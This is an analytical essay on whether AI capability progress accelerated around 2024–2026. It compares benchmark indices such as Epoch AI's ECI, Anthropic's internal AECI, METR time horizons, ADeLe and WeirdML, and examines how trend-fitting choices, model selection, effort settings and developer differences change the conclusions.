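New models are especially hard to rate because they have few votes when they set a record. *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of Michigan Engineering, 2025) reports that the university's researchers found Bradley-Terry ratings accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models, and that a newer model could otherwise look stronger than it was. Since July 2025, Arena has given more weight to pairings with fewer votes to counter the imbalance. This treats models more evenly but widens the margins of error, so small gains between records have become harder to confirm.

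Arena also recalculates all the ratings as votes arrive, but this usually changes them little over a few weeks. Gemini 4 Carbon was rated 1528 in late October, 1526 on 18 November (Arena, 2026) and 1527 four days later.

When measuring progress over several years, taking both models' ratings from the same day's ranking is safer than comparing two old leaderboards, because the same method then applies to both. The original GPT-4 is still in the text ranking, in 307th place. But withdrawn models get no new votes, so their ratings depend on what earlier visitors asked and liked, and they are linked to today's leaders only through a chain of intermediate models.

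## Which tasks are tested

Two indices can cover the same models and use the same statistical methods but still show different trends because they test different tasks. Suppose the best models' scores on coding tasks go from rising 6 points a year to rising 14, while their scores on all other tasks keep rising 6 points a year. If coding tasks make up 80% of a simple average, the average goes from rising 6 points a year to rising 12.4, roughly double. If they make up 20%, its growth increases only to 7.6 points a year, a change that noise could easily hide.

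### Three series that sped up and one that did not

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) applies the same procedure to four series: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two that Epoch AI built for the report using item response theory on individual questions. One of these two is a mathematics index that runs from competition problems to FrontierMath. The other is based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

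Epoch AI first rescaled the WeirdML scores, because a model can get some answers right by guessing and some problems have a ceiling below 100%. On the new scale, 0% is the guessing rate and 100% is the ceiling. If guessing gives 25% and the ceiling is 95%, for example, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each series. In the formulas, y is the score and t is the time since the first observation.

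| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| One line | y = a + bt | constant |
| Two separate lines | one line for reasoning models, one for the rest | may jump and change with reasoning models |
| Line with at most one corner | corner chosen from the data | changes once, or never |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
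| Power law | y = a + b(t + t_0)^p, with p above 1 | rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t_0 − t) | becomes infinite at time t_0 |

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, even if the extra bend only reflects noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, predicted the later scores, then added one observation and repeated this. The method, called expanding-window cross-validation, imitates a forecaster who learns about new models as they come out. Epoch AI measured the errors over several periods and decided in advance to rely mainly on the forecasts for the following six months. It also removed observations to see whether another curve would then forecast best, which it describes as an approximate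 check and not a formal statistical test.

ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across the three, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three results are not fully independent, since ECI includes some of the tests in the mathematics index.

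In each of these series, several other upward-bending curves also forecast well. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that it sped up only once. A single change in 2024 and a pace that keeps rising imply very different forecasts for 2028, but Epoch AI could not estimate the growth rate precisely enough to tell which pattern is right.

A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests that the test's conditions explain this. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on working under such limits.

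There may also be too little data to show a change. The WeirdML series covers only about one year before reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI finds that non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year on ECI. At that pace, the frontier would have risen 6 points in that time, about the width of the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 alone. If WeirdML scores are similarly uncertain, the earlier pace could have been half or double the estimate. The straight line is a reason to doubt that the acceleration was universal, but it does not show that progress on WeirdML stayed steady.

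### Nearly straight lines on 18 scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of tasks than WeirdML, which tests one kind, and sorts questions by the abilities they require. Its collection, ADeLe, contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A language model rated every question on 18 dimensions, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones. Eleven dimensions are cognitive, such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual a question is and how much work it involves.

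The ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. In the Sally-Anne test, the test-taker predicts where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. This test may rate 4 on understanding other minds and 0 on quantitative reasoning. A model's ability on a dimension is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions where no other dimension has a higher demand. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four dimensions should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand, 4, exceeds its ability of 2. Unlike ECI scores, these abilities do not change when new models are added to the comparison.

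Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, and 21 now have scores. When the 18 dimensions are combined into ten groups, the record scores in almost every group rise in a nearly straight line with release date. The main exception is attention and scanning, where a straight line fits less well. The pace did not obviously change in any group when reasoning models arrived.

ADeLe's dimension for the amount of work can be compared directly with METR's results. Above the lowest levels, each level represents ten times as much human working time as the one before, and level 5 begins at 16 hours. A straight line on this scale therefore means that task length grows exponentially at a constant rate. METR also finds exponential growth, but Epoch AI found that it accelerated in METR's data. METR's tasks are mostly software projects that models work through with tools, while ADeLe's are text-only questions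 that models answer without tools. Progress could have sped up on METR's kind of task but not on ADeLe's, even when both take a person equally long.

A good straight-line fit is weak evidence against acceleration, though. If the pace rises from 6 points a year to 14 exactly halfway through a series without noise, a single line still explains 96% of the variation. The ADeLe trends come from fitting a line and looking at the chart, without testing, as Epoch AI did, whether a bent curve forecasts better.

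The top of the scale is also unreliable. No question is rated above 5, but the best models' abilities are now above 5 on every dimension, so their scores depend on how rarely they fail questions that are too easy for them. If each level of ability adds 2 to the log-odds of a correct answer, and the answer key is wrong for 3% of level-5 questions, models with true abilities of 6, 7 and 8 would appear to have abilities of about 5.9, 6.5 and 6.7. These errors would make steady progress look like a slowdown and could hide an acceleration by making it look like steady progress.

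The set of models also lacks Anthropic's Claude models, which have been especially strong at the long software tasks on which METR sees fast growth. ADeLe has no agentic tasks either. The trends are therefore compatible with a large acceleration in agentic work, and they don't settle how much progress sped up on ordinary questions.

Zhou and colleagues also found that scores on the knowledge dimensions depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason step by step did better on logic, quantitative problems, learning new abstractions and understanding other minds. When reasoning models arrive, an index with many knowledge questions should therefore rise less than one with many logic problems.

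### Claude Mythos Preview on two charts

In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview appeared far ahead of trend on one chart and close to trend on another. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April without releasing it to the public. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic introduced an internal version of ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI).

AECI uses Epoch AI's method and draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data. Anthropic adds hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Only a few models and tests connect the internal results with the public ones, so Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable to public ECI scores.

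To look for acceleration, Anthropic fitted a line with one bend to its own record-setting models, placing the bend at each of three earlier models in turn. The pace after the bend was 1.86 to 4.3 times the pace before it. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on LessWrong, reports that the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the bend at Opus 4.6. The second result depends entirely on Mythos Preview, the only record-setting model after Opus 4.6.

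The model's distance from the old trend is a steadier measure. A comment under the essay quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which puts the earlier pace at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that trend. At the old pace, 5.8 points would take about five months. Todd's newsletter post *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes the jump as about six months of progress in two months.

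Epoch AI had not yet published an official score for Mythos Preview, so the commentator Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale and got about 161. Epoch AI's September trend line for reasoning models, extended back to 7 April, gives 159.7, which puts the model only about a month ahead of that trend.

Todd first suspected that the two indices tested different things, with more agentic coding in Anthropic's and more influence from hard mathematics in Epoch AI's, but accepted a reader's correction that both charts used the same AECI scores. Converting a score to another scale does not change which tests it is based on, so the charts cannot show how a different set of tests would have affected the results.

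Anthropic's chart and Naam's differ mainly in which models they compare Mythos Preview with. Anthropic's uses the company's own earlier models, while Naam's uses the best models from any company. The jump is large on Epoch AI's scale too. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on ECI in February, 2.3 points below Epoch AI's line for all developers, and two months later Mythos Preview was 1.3 points above it. That 6-point gain would take about five months at 14 points a year.

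Much of the jump therefore looks like a developer catching up. METR's later examination of AECI fits this explanation, because adding other laboratories' models reduced the acceleration. Naam's conversion is uncertain, and *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that its score for Claude 3 Opus does not match the public one. But Epoch AI's own data lead to a similar conclusion. Its score for Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, was 162.5 in June, when the trend line stood at 162.1. (The line is not an independent check, because Fable 5 is one of the record-setters that Epoch AI fitted it to.)

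A scaling error could affect the comparison with other companies but not the jump itself. Todd reports hearing that Anthropic set the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead of the original, at 130, which made Anthropic's scores too high. Correcting this would bring the converted score even closer to trend but wouldn't change the ratio between the two paces on Anthropic's own chart. In its July and September cards, Anthropic names the original June 2024 version as the reference.

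Anthropic may also have done an unusually large training run. Todd infers from a price about five times as high that the model is about five times as large, and points out that a company can't repeat such an increase every two months. Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was only 1.0 point above the old AECI line. In the newsletter post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi takes this as evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead because of its size. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders don't know how much computing power Anthropic used.

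In July, model size became a less complete explanation for the Mythos jump, because Claude Opus 5 also scored above the old trend. It scored 162.1, up from 155.5 for Opus 4.8 in May, a gain that would have taken nearly six months at the old pace. The gap is approximate because the two scores come from different sets of tests. Even so, size alone can explain the Mythos jump only if Anthropic also made the Opus models larger or found a way to pass the larger model's abilities on to them.

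### How much the basket could have added

Anthropic names the choice of tests as its greatest uncertainty. A different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview's strengths more or less prominent in its AECI score. Few tests were difficult enough for a model this capable, so the score also had a wide margin of error.

In cybersecurity, the choice of test can greatly change how large an advance appears. In results that Anthropic published in May, Mythos Preview produced a full working exploit in 70.8% of trials on flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software flaws from a description, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.8%. The gap on the Firefox test is still much larger after converting the scores to log-odds, at 3.2 units compared with 0.3.

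Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. Most of them test exploit building, and Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in this skill. A general index that gave such tests more weight would have moved further from its old trend in April.

Anthropic removed groups of tests and models to check whether its result depended on particular tests, and found that the acceleration ratio stayed relatively stable. For its error bars, it refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the tests. This resampling shows how much a few individual tests matter, but not how the result would change with a set of tests chosen for a different purpose. If three-quarters of the tests involved coding, so would about three-quarters of each sample.

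The share of coding in AECI is not public. Todd cites the index's close match with METR's time horizons as a sign that it includes a lot of agentic coding. But Epoch AI's own index also closely matched METR's time horizons, so the match doesn't show how the two indices differ in their mix of tasks.

Converting ECI scores to time horizons doesn't give precise predictions. For *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, abstatisticalconsulting had to read the scores off Anthropic's chart before converting them. Todd expected Mythos Preview to have a time horizon of around 40 hours, while *Over eight months of progress in two* calculated 87 hours from the same jump in score.

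### What later models scored

If Mythos Preview had started a faster trend, later models should have scored further and further above the old trend line. The table shows AECI scores from successive system cards.

| Model | May 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | – | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.3 | 158.9 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | – | – | – |
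| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 161.3 | 161.3 | 159.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 162.1 | 160.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | – | – | 162.0 |

Comparisons are safest within a column, because Anthropic adds tests and refits the index with each new snapshot. The May scores come from only 11 tests. Between June and September, Mythos 5's score fell by 1.8 points, more than six weeks of progress at the old pace, although the model had not changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 notes that such shifts are well within the error bars.

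In the June column, Mythos 5 is 2.4 points above Mythos Preview, which came out two months earlier. The old pace of 13.6 points a year would have added 2.3 points in two months. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was on the old trend after a one-time upward shift, which it would not expect if the acceleration compounded from one model to the next. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and described the results as consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, although the tasks were not hard enough to find the upper limit of the model's abilities.

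Anthropic called the July result for Opus 5 statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. By September, Mythos 5.1 was 2.5 points above Mythos 5 after 12 weeks, a pace of about 11 points a year. Anthropic took this as further evidence of a one-time jump. The intervals around these scores are roughly 10 points wide, so the scores are consistent with a one-time jump but don't rule out a moderately faster pace.

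In its autumn examination, which included unreleased models, METR estimated the pace since October 2025 at about 29 points a year. This makes a one-time jump a less certain explanation. Adding a single jump of 5.8 points to a year of growth at the old pace would give about 21 points, or up to 24 if you fit a line to the whole year. That is close to the lower end of METR's interval but well below its central estimate. Anthropic's unreleased models may have advanced faster than the public ones, or there may have been more than one jump.

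Even a lasting acceleration in AECI would not show that AI had begun to speed up its own development. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. It did not publish the details, so outsiders can't check this.

### Whether progress sped up most where answers can be checked

Epoch AI notes that its three accelerating series consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer. Such tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high marks. Business strategy is less suitable because nobody can cheaply judge a million attempts, as a program can with code. Developers used this kind of training much more heavily from about the time the acceleration began, so progress may have sped up less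 in work that is hard to mark.

Evidence from late 2026 supports this. In its contribution to Anthropic's September card, METR found Mythos 5.1 especially strong at tasks with clear measures of success and plenty of objective feedback. The model did particularly well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, although METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained it for similar tasks. It performed below expert level on an open-ended research project and at judging conceptual arguments. However, these results compare abilities at one date, and a model can be weaker at research judgement than at coding even if both are improving at the same speed.

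Arena ratings may be rising slowly because visitors' prompts often have no single correct answer, but voters' limited judgement could also explain the slow rise.

WeirdML is a problem for the simplest version of the explanation, that progress accelerates when a computer can check the answers. A computer can measure the accuracy of the programs that models write for WeirdML, yet the scores show no acceleration. Epoch AI's account of WeirdML depends instead on what developers trained models to do, which outsiders can rarely find out. This reasoning could become circular, because one could say after the fact that developers must have targeted every test where progress sped up and neglected every test where it did not.

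Zhou and colleagues found a gain in understanding other minds, which is not an obvious target for automatic marking. Some of what models learn from mathematics and code may therefore carry over to other work. If that transfer is strong, progress on hard-to-check tasks could have sped up too, perhaps with a delay.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* dates the break in ECI to April 2024, five months before the first public reasoning models. The break could still have coincided with their release, because Epoch AI found a one-time jump as well as a faster pace. When a line that can change slope but cannot jump is fitted to such data, the change in slope appears too early. If the pace rose from 6 to 14 points a year in September 2024, a simultaneous jump of 3.3 points would be enough to move the fitted break back to April.

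The best evidence against the explanation would be a long series of results on work that only experts can judge, such as legal advice or research plans, showing a change of pace in late 2024 as large as the one in mathematics. The experts would have to mark old and new models' work together, without knowing which was which, because changing standards could otherwise create or hide a change. A checkable skill that developers had openly trained for but that still improved at a constant pace would also count against the explanation. Epoch AI says that its analysis was limited by the shortage of tests covering a long enough range of models, and it wants to add areas outside programming and mathematics.

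An easier experiment would be to rerun the old and new models on the same WeirdML programming problems with more attempts and outside tools. If the trend then sped up, the original limits on attempts and tools would probably explain the straight line. If it stayed straight, and there were enough early models to reveal a change, Epoch AI would need another explanation for the lack of acceleration.

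## Which models are counted and how the trend line is drawn

Two readers can disagree about growth even when they use the same index. Epoch AI has published two trends for ECI. One is a single line that bends in April 2024, when the pace rises from about 8 points a year to about 15. The other is a pair of lines, rising 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. The recent pace is nearly the same in both trends, but the earlier pace differs, and only the second trend allows for a sudden jump when reasoning models arrived.

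### What each trend is fitted to

| | Bent line | Separate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Models fitted | 17 that set an overall record | 10 that set a record among non-reasoning models, 13 among reasoning models |
| Point of change | chosen from the data | set by the type of model |
| Jump allowed | no | yes |
| Earlier pace | 8.3 | 6.4 |
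| Later pace | 15.5 | 14.2 |

The separate lines are 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, the day o1-mini came out. That gap equals almost nine months of growth at the earlier pace. Fitting the bent line means counting those 4.7 points as ordinary growth.

Half of the ten non-reasoning models were never at the overall frontier. They came out after o1-mini and scored below the best reasoning model of the time, but Epoch AI counts them because they beat every earlier non-reasoning model. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the non-reasoning record rose 7.6 points in eight months, or 11 points a year. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it had risen only 3 points a year. Progress among non-reasoning models therefore also accelerated in 2024, which makes it harder to credit the whole change to reasoning models.

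Epoch AI tried 5,000 candidate dates for the bend and kept the one with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. Trying many dates will always turn up some bend that fits better than a straight line, because random ups and downs look like a bend somewhere. Epoch AI therefore compared the bent and straight lines using AIC and BIC, scores that improve with a closer fit and worsen with each adjustable number. The bent line scored better by 5.2 points on AIC and 3.4 on BIC.

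That comparison counts the date of the bend as one adjustable number. A search over thousands of dates arguably gives the line more freedom than that. Counting the date as two numbers would cut the BIC margin to 0.6, and counting it as three would put the straight line ahead. On AIC, the bent line would still win by about a point. Epoch AI also repeated the comparison on 2,000 resampled sets of record-setters, and the bent line won on BIC in about 80% of them. This is decent evidence of a change in pace, but it comes from 17 points, and Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve in that analysis. (Its later comparison of eight curves did.)

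The date of the bend is less certain than its existence. Resampling gives a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024, which ends before the first reasoning models came out. The single entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in the data for the bent line may have shifted the estimated date earlier. That entry has a score of 132.3 and a date of 24 May 2024, but Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists two versions of the model, one from May at 127.2 and one from September at 132.7. It seems likely that the entry combined the later version's score with the earlier version's date. If so, the frontier in the data reaches 132 about four months too soon.

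### How much depends on the earliest models

The bent line starts with Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021 with a score of 104.0. Three months later, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6. The frontier score rose only another 8.6 points over the next two years or so, when GPT-4 Turbo came out in April 2024. The early pace is 10 points a year if measured from Gopher to GPT-4 Turbo, but 4 if measured from GPT-3.5.

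Neither starting point is well measured. Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110 and GPT-3.5's from 104 to 122. Epoch AI advises caution with all ECI estimates for models from before 2023, because few benchmark results exist for them. To include these models, it had to accept some with three scores instead of the usual four. It reports that leaving them out does not substantially change its conclusions.

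Starting in 2023 avoids those models but makes the trend depend heavily on GPT-4's score. On the September 2026 values, the 3.8-point gain from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 3 points a year, but GPT-4's interval is so wide that the true pace could be anywhere from zero to 7. Starting from Claude 3 Opus, which scored 126.5 in February 2024, and keeping the same end point raises the pace to 11 points a year, because almost all the growth came in the last four months of the period.

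GPT-4 has a similar effect on the fitted line for non-reasoning models. It came out almost a year before the next model in the series, so it strongly influences the slope. Without GPT-4, a line through the other nine models rises 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4, and the ratio of the reasoning pace to the non-reasoning pace falls from 2.2 to 1.3.

The 1.3 figure isn't a better estimate, because removing GPT-4 also removes the year after its release from the calculation, and the frontier did rise slowly that year, as far as anyone can tell. A fairer check keeps GPT-4 and varies its score across its interval. The non-reasoning pace then ranges from 4.7 to 8.8 points a year, and the ratio from 3.0 to 1.6. Growth sped up in every case, but the size of the speedup depends largely on one poorly measured model.

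### Moving the boundary by a day

A simpler way to measure pace is to subtract the frontier score at the start of a period from the score at the end. The result can depend heavily on the boundary between periods. The table shows the pace in points a year for three boundaries, using the September 2026 values.

| Boundary | Frontier that day | GPT-4 to boundary | Boundary to GPT-5 | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 |
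|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2024 | 130.0 | 2.5 | 22.1 | 14.9 |
| 12 September 2024 (o1-mini) | 136.6 | 7.0 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| 17 December 2024 (o1) | 142.7 | 9.3 | 11.5 | 14.9 |

All three rows use the same scores but place the boundary at different dates. With the first boundary, growth slowed by a third after GPT-5. With the boundary one day later, growth was steady, and with the boundary at o1, it sped up by 30%.

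The first row is the easiest to fault because the frontier rises in steps, and a period that begins the day before one record and ends on the day of another contains one step too many for its length. In the other two rows, every period runs from one record to another, so none has an extra step. Choosing between those two rows is harder because both o1-mini and o1 are reasonable starting points. However, o1 was 1.6 points above Epoch AI's line for reasoning models and o1-mini was 0.7 below it, and such differences matter over periods of less than a year. Fitting a line to all the records reduces this problem because the estimate no longer depends on just one model at each end of the period.

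### Counting one developer or all of them

METR's study of Anthropic shows how much the choice of developers matters. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

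The estimate relies partly on the AECI ratio of 1.9, which has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The choice of method therefore adds uncertainty, mostly on the low side, that the interval does not cover.

Globaia summarises METR's two explanations for why adding other developers' models lowers the ratio to 1.4. One is that Anthropic may have trailed the frontier in 2025, in which case part of its later growth was catching up and 1.4 is closer to the truth. The other is that other developers may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. That would have inflated the earlier frontier and made the later rise look too small, so 1.4 would be too low.

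The same drop appears in Epoch AI's public scores. Claude 3 Opus set the overall record in February 2024 and Claude Fable 5 set it in June 2026, so a calculation for Anthropic alone and one for the whole industry can begin and end with the same two models. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its best model up to then, on 29 September 2025, it scored 146.9, while the industry's best model, GPT-5, scored 150.0.

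| Pace in points a year | Before 29 September 2025 | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Best model from any developer | 14.8 | 18.0 | 1.2 |

Anthropic's 3-point deficit on that one day accounts for the whole difference between the ratios. ECI is built from benchmarks, so it cannot show whether the deficit was real or came from other developers' tuning.

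On METR's own tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 137 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of 122, according to the figures Epoch AI published with the bent line. The gap is about a sixth of a doubling, whereas 3 ECI points correspond to more than half a doubling at Epoch AI's launch rate. Anthropic's models may therefore have been closer to the frontier than their benchmark scores implied, as expected under METR's second explanation. This evidence is weak because Sonnet 4.5's interval runs from 56 to 254 minutes and METR's software tasks suit Anthropic's models.

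Tuning could also have the opposite effect. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would raise its AECI scores relative to independent evaluations.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues on LessWrong (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, opened in 2024) that the 2024 break in the ECI trend came mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving faster and took over the frontier, so for a while the industry trend was OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. On this account, each company sped up once, at a different time, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. The writer suggests that the later break may be the same gain from large-scale training of reasoning models, reaching Anthropic about a year after OpenAI.

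Epoch AI's September scores are consistent with a speed-up at Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic's best model gained 11 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 13 a year from there to Sonnet 4.5, and 22 a year from there to Fable 5. OpenAI's best model showed no comparable speed-up in late 2025, gaining 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 17 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro.

The timing of the acceleration does not show what caused it. METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026, although it thinks other factors were probably important in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this guess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.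 Whatever the cause, it is a mistake to count the 2024 break in ECI and the 2025 break in AECI as two successive doublings of the industry's pace.

### Public and unreleased models

METR's chart also includes models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that adding them raised the estimated ratio to 1.9, from about 1.7 in Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5. He accepts that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no other change in pace, could fit the public models alone, but thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

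A jump combined with a smaller acceleration remains possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart several times with different models and trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fit the scores well. Starting the faster pace ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the new model, raised the multiple to 1.69. Globaia describes an analysis for the publication Scheme in which Norman, Landes and Waterman put the lasting speedup at 1.2 to 1.5 times if the jump came from one larger training run.

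METR's report gives some reason to doubt that last explanation, because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay finds this hard to reconcile with how far Mythos Preview was ahead of Opus 4.7. One possibility is that Mythos Preview used about as much compute as the trend predicted, while the Opus models used less.

The choice of model family also changes the result. Without the Mythos models and most of the mid-sized Sonnet models, dprkay's recent trend rises 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points for the Mythos line. The two rates cannot both continue for long, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos ones. dprkay suggests that Opus is catching up by learning from Mythos' outputs. If so, part of Opus' growth is temporary.

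Including unreleased models can also distort the trend if a chart mixes release dates with completion dates. Suppose a company always finishes its models three months before releasing them, and capability rises by a steady 15 points a year. A chart that used release dates for old models and completion dates for the newest would show an extra three months of progress, or 3.75 points, in its final period. If that period were a year long, the pace would seem to have risen by 25%. The same distortion would appear on a chart of public models if companies started releasing their models three months sooner after finishing them.

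This probably explains little of METR's result. The chart includes an early version of Mythos Preview as well as the newest models, so the change from one kind of date to the other does not occur only at the end. Two of the unreleased models share their dates with public ones, and dprkay finds gaps of only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace.

### Effort settings and frequent releases

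An index has to choose one score for a model that can work at several levels of effort. In the data for the bent line, Epoch AI labels its scores for o3 and GPT-5 "high" and its score for GPT-5.2 "xhigh". GPT-4 and GPT-4o have no effort setting. Part of the growth since 2024 therefore comes from models doing more work on each question. This helps users who need the best possible answer, but users with a fixed budget per question would have seen slower growth.

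The settings also differ between indices. In the same publication, Epoch AI compares ECI with METR's time horizons. METR ran o3 and GPT-5 at medium effort for those measurements. If higher effort would have lengthened their time horizons, medium effort lowered the newer models' scores but not GPT-4's. This could be one reason why Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration in METR's series than in ECI, but nobody has published a test of this.

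Five of the 13 record-setters on the reasoning line are OpenAI's Pro models, which use extra computing power for each answer. The Pro models' lead over the ordinary versions has grown.

| Model | Ordinary version | Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

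OpenAI's ordinary models gained 12 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. If the comparison ends with GPT-5.5 Pro instead, the gain is 17 points a year. Pro models affect the longer trend much less, partly because the last model to set a record, Claude Fable 5, is not a Pro model. Excluding all Pro models lowers the slope of the line through the record-setting reasoning models from 14.2 to 13.2 points a year.

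More frequent releases can raise the measured frontier slightly even if the models are no better. As with private variants on Arena, the highest of many noisy scores is probably too high. GPT-5.4 Pro's 90% interval is about 5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 1.6. With errors of that size, the best of three equally capable models would score about 1.3 points too high on average, and the best of ten about 2.4. If the number of close competitors grew from three to ten over two years, the pace would look about half a point a year faster. That is far too little to explain a rise from 6 points a year to 14, but people sometimes draw conclusions from differences of about that size in a few months of records.

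## Why indices that rank models alike can still disagree about growth

Two stitched indices rank OpenAI's o1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol alike but disagree about whether growth slowed after GPT-5. On the unofficial index built from Artificial Analysis' test results, the pace fell from about 580 points a year to about 360. On Epoch AI's September 2026 ECI values, the pace barely changed.

Both indices rank GPT-5 between o1 and Sol, but a ranking doesn't show how close it is to each. GPT-5's score is 53% of the way from o1's to Sol's on the unofficial index and 40% of the way on ECI. OpenAI released it 41% of the way through the 19 months between the o1 and Sol releases, so ECI shows steady growth and the unofficial index shows a slowdown.

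Adding an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, shows when the two scales part.

| Step | Unofficial index | ECI | Unofficial points per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo to o1 | 670 | 15.1 | 44 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 371 | 7.3 | 51 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 329 | 11.1 | 30 |

If the scales differed only in their units, the last column would be constant. It changes little until GPT-5 and then drops by about 40%. (The first row uses the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. With the November 2023 version, the rate would be 40.)

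A shortage of hard tests may have narrowed the gaps between the top models' scores on the unofficial index. By its author's count, only two of its tests had a difficulty above the best model's ability in mid-2026, so the newest models' scores depended heavily on tests they had nearly mastered. The Progress Index would be a useful third comparison, but its scores aren't public.

### Whether the gap is larger than the error

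The step from GPT-5 to Sol is 0.89 times the step from o1 to GPT-5 on the unofficial index, but 1.5 times on ECI. If ECI's score for o1 is right, Sol would have to score 156.5 on ECI for the two indices to agree, but the bottom of Sol's 90% interval is 158.7. If Sol's score is right, o1 would have to score 137.5, but the bottom of o1's interval is 140.9.

An error in one score is therefore an unlikely explanation, but both scores could be somewhat wrong. ECI is about 2.4 standard errors from agreement if their errors are independent, and 1.8 if the errors always go in the same direction. The unofficial index also has errors but no published intervals. If its errors were as large as ECI's, the 2.4 would drop to 1.7. The disagreement is probably more than noise, but three models are too few to establish that.

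The unofficial index is also one person's work. Its author had not released the code when the results came out, which makes it hard to check how much the slowdown depends on particular choices.

### How linking sets the distances

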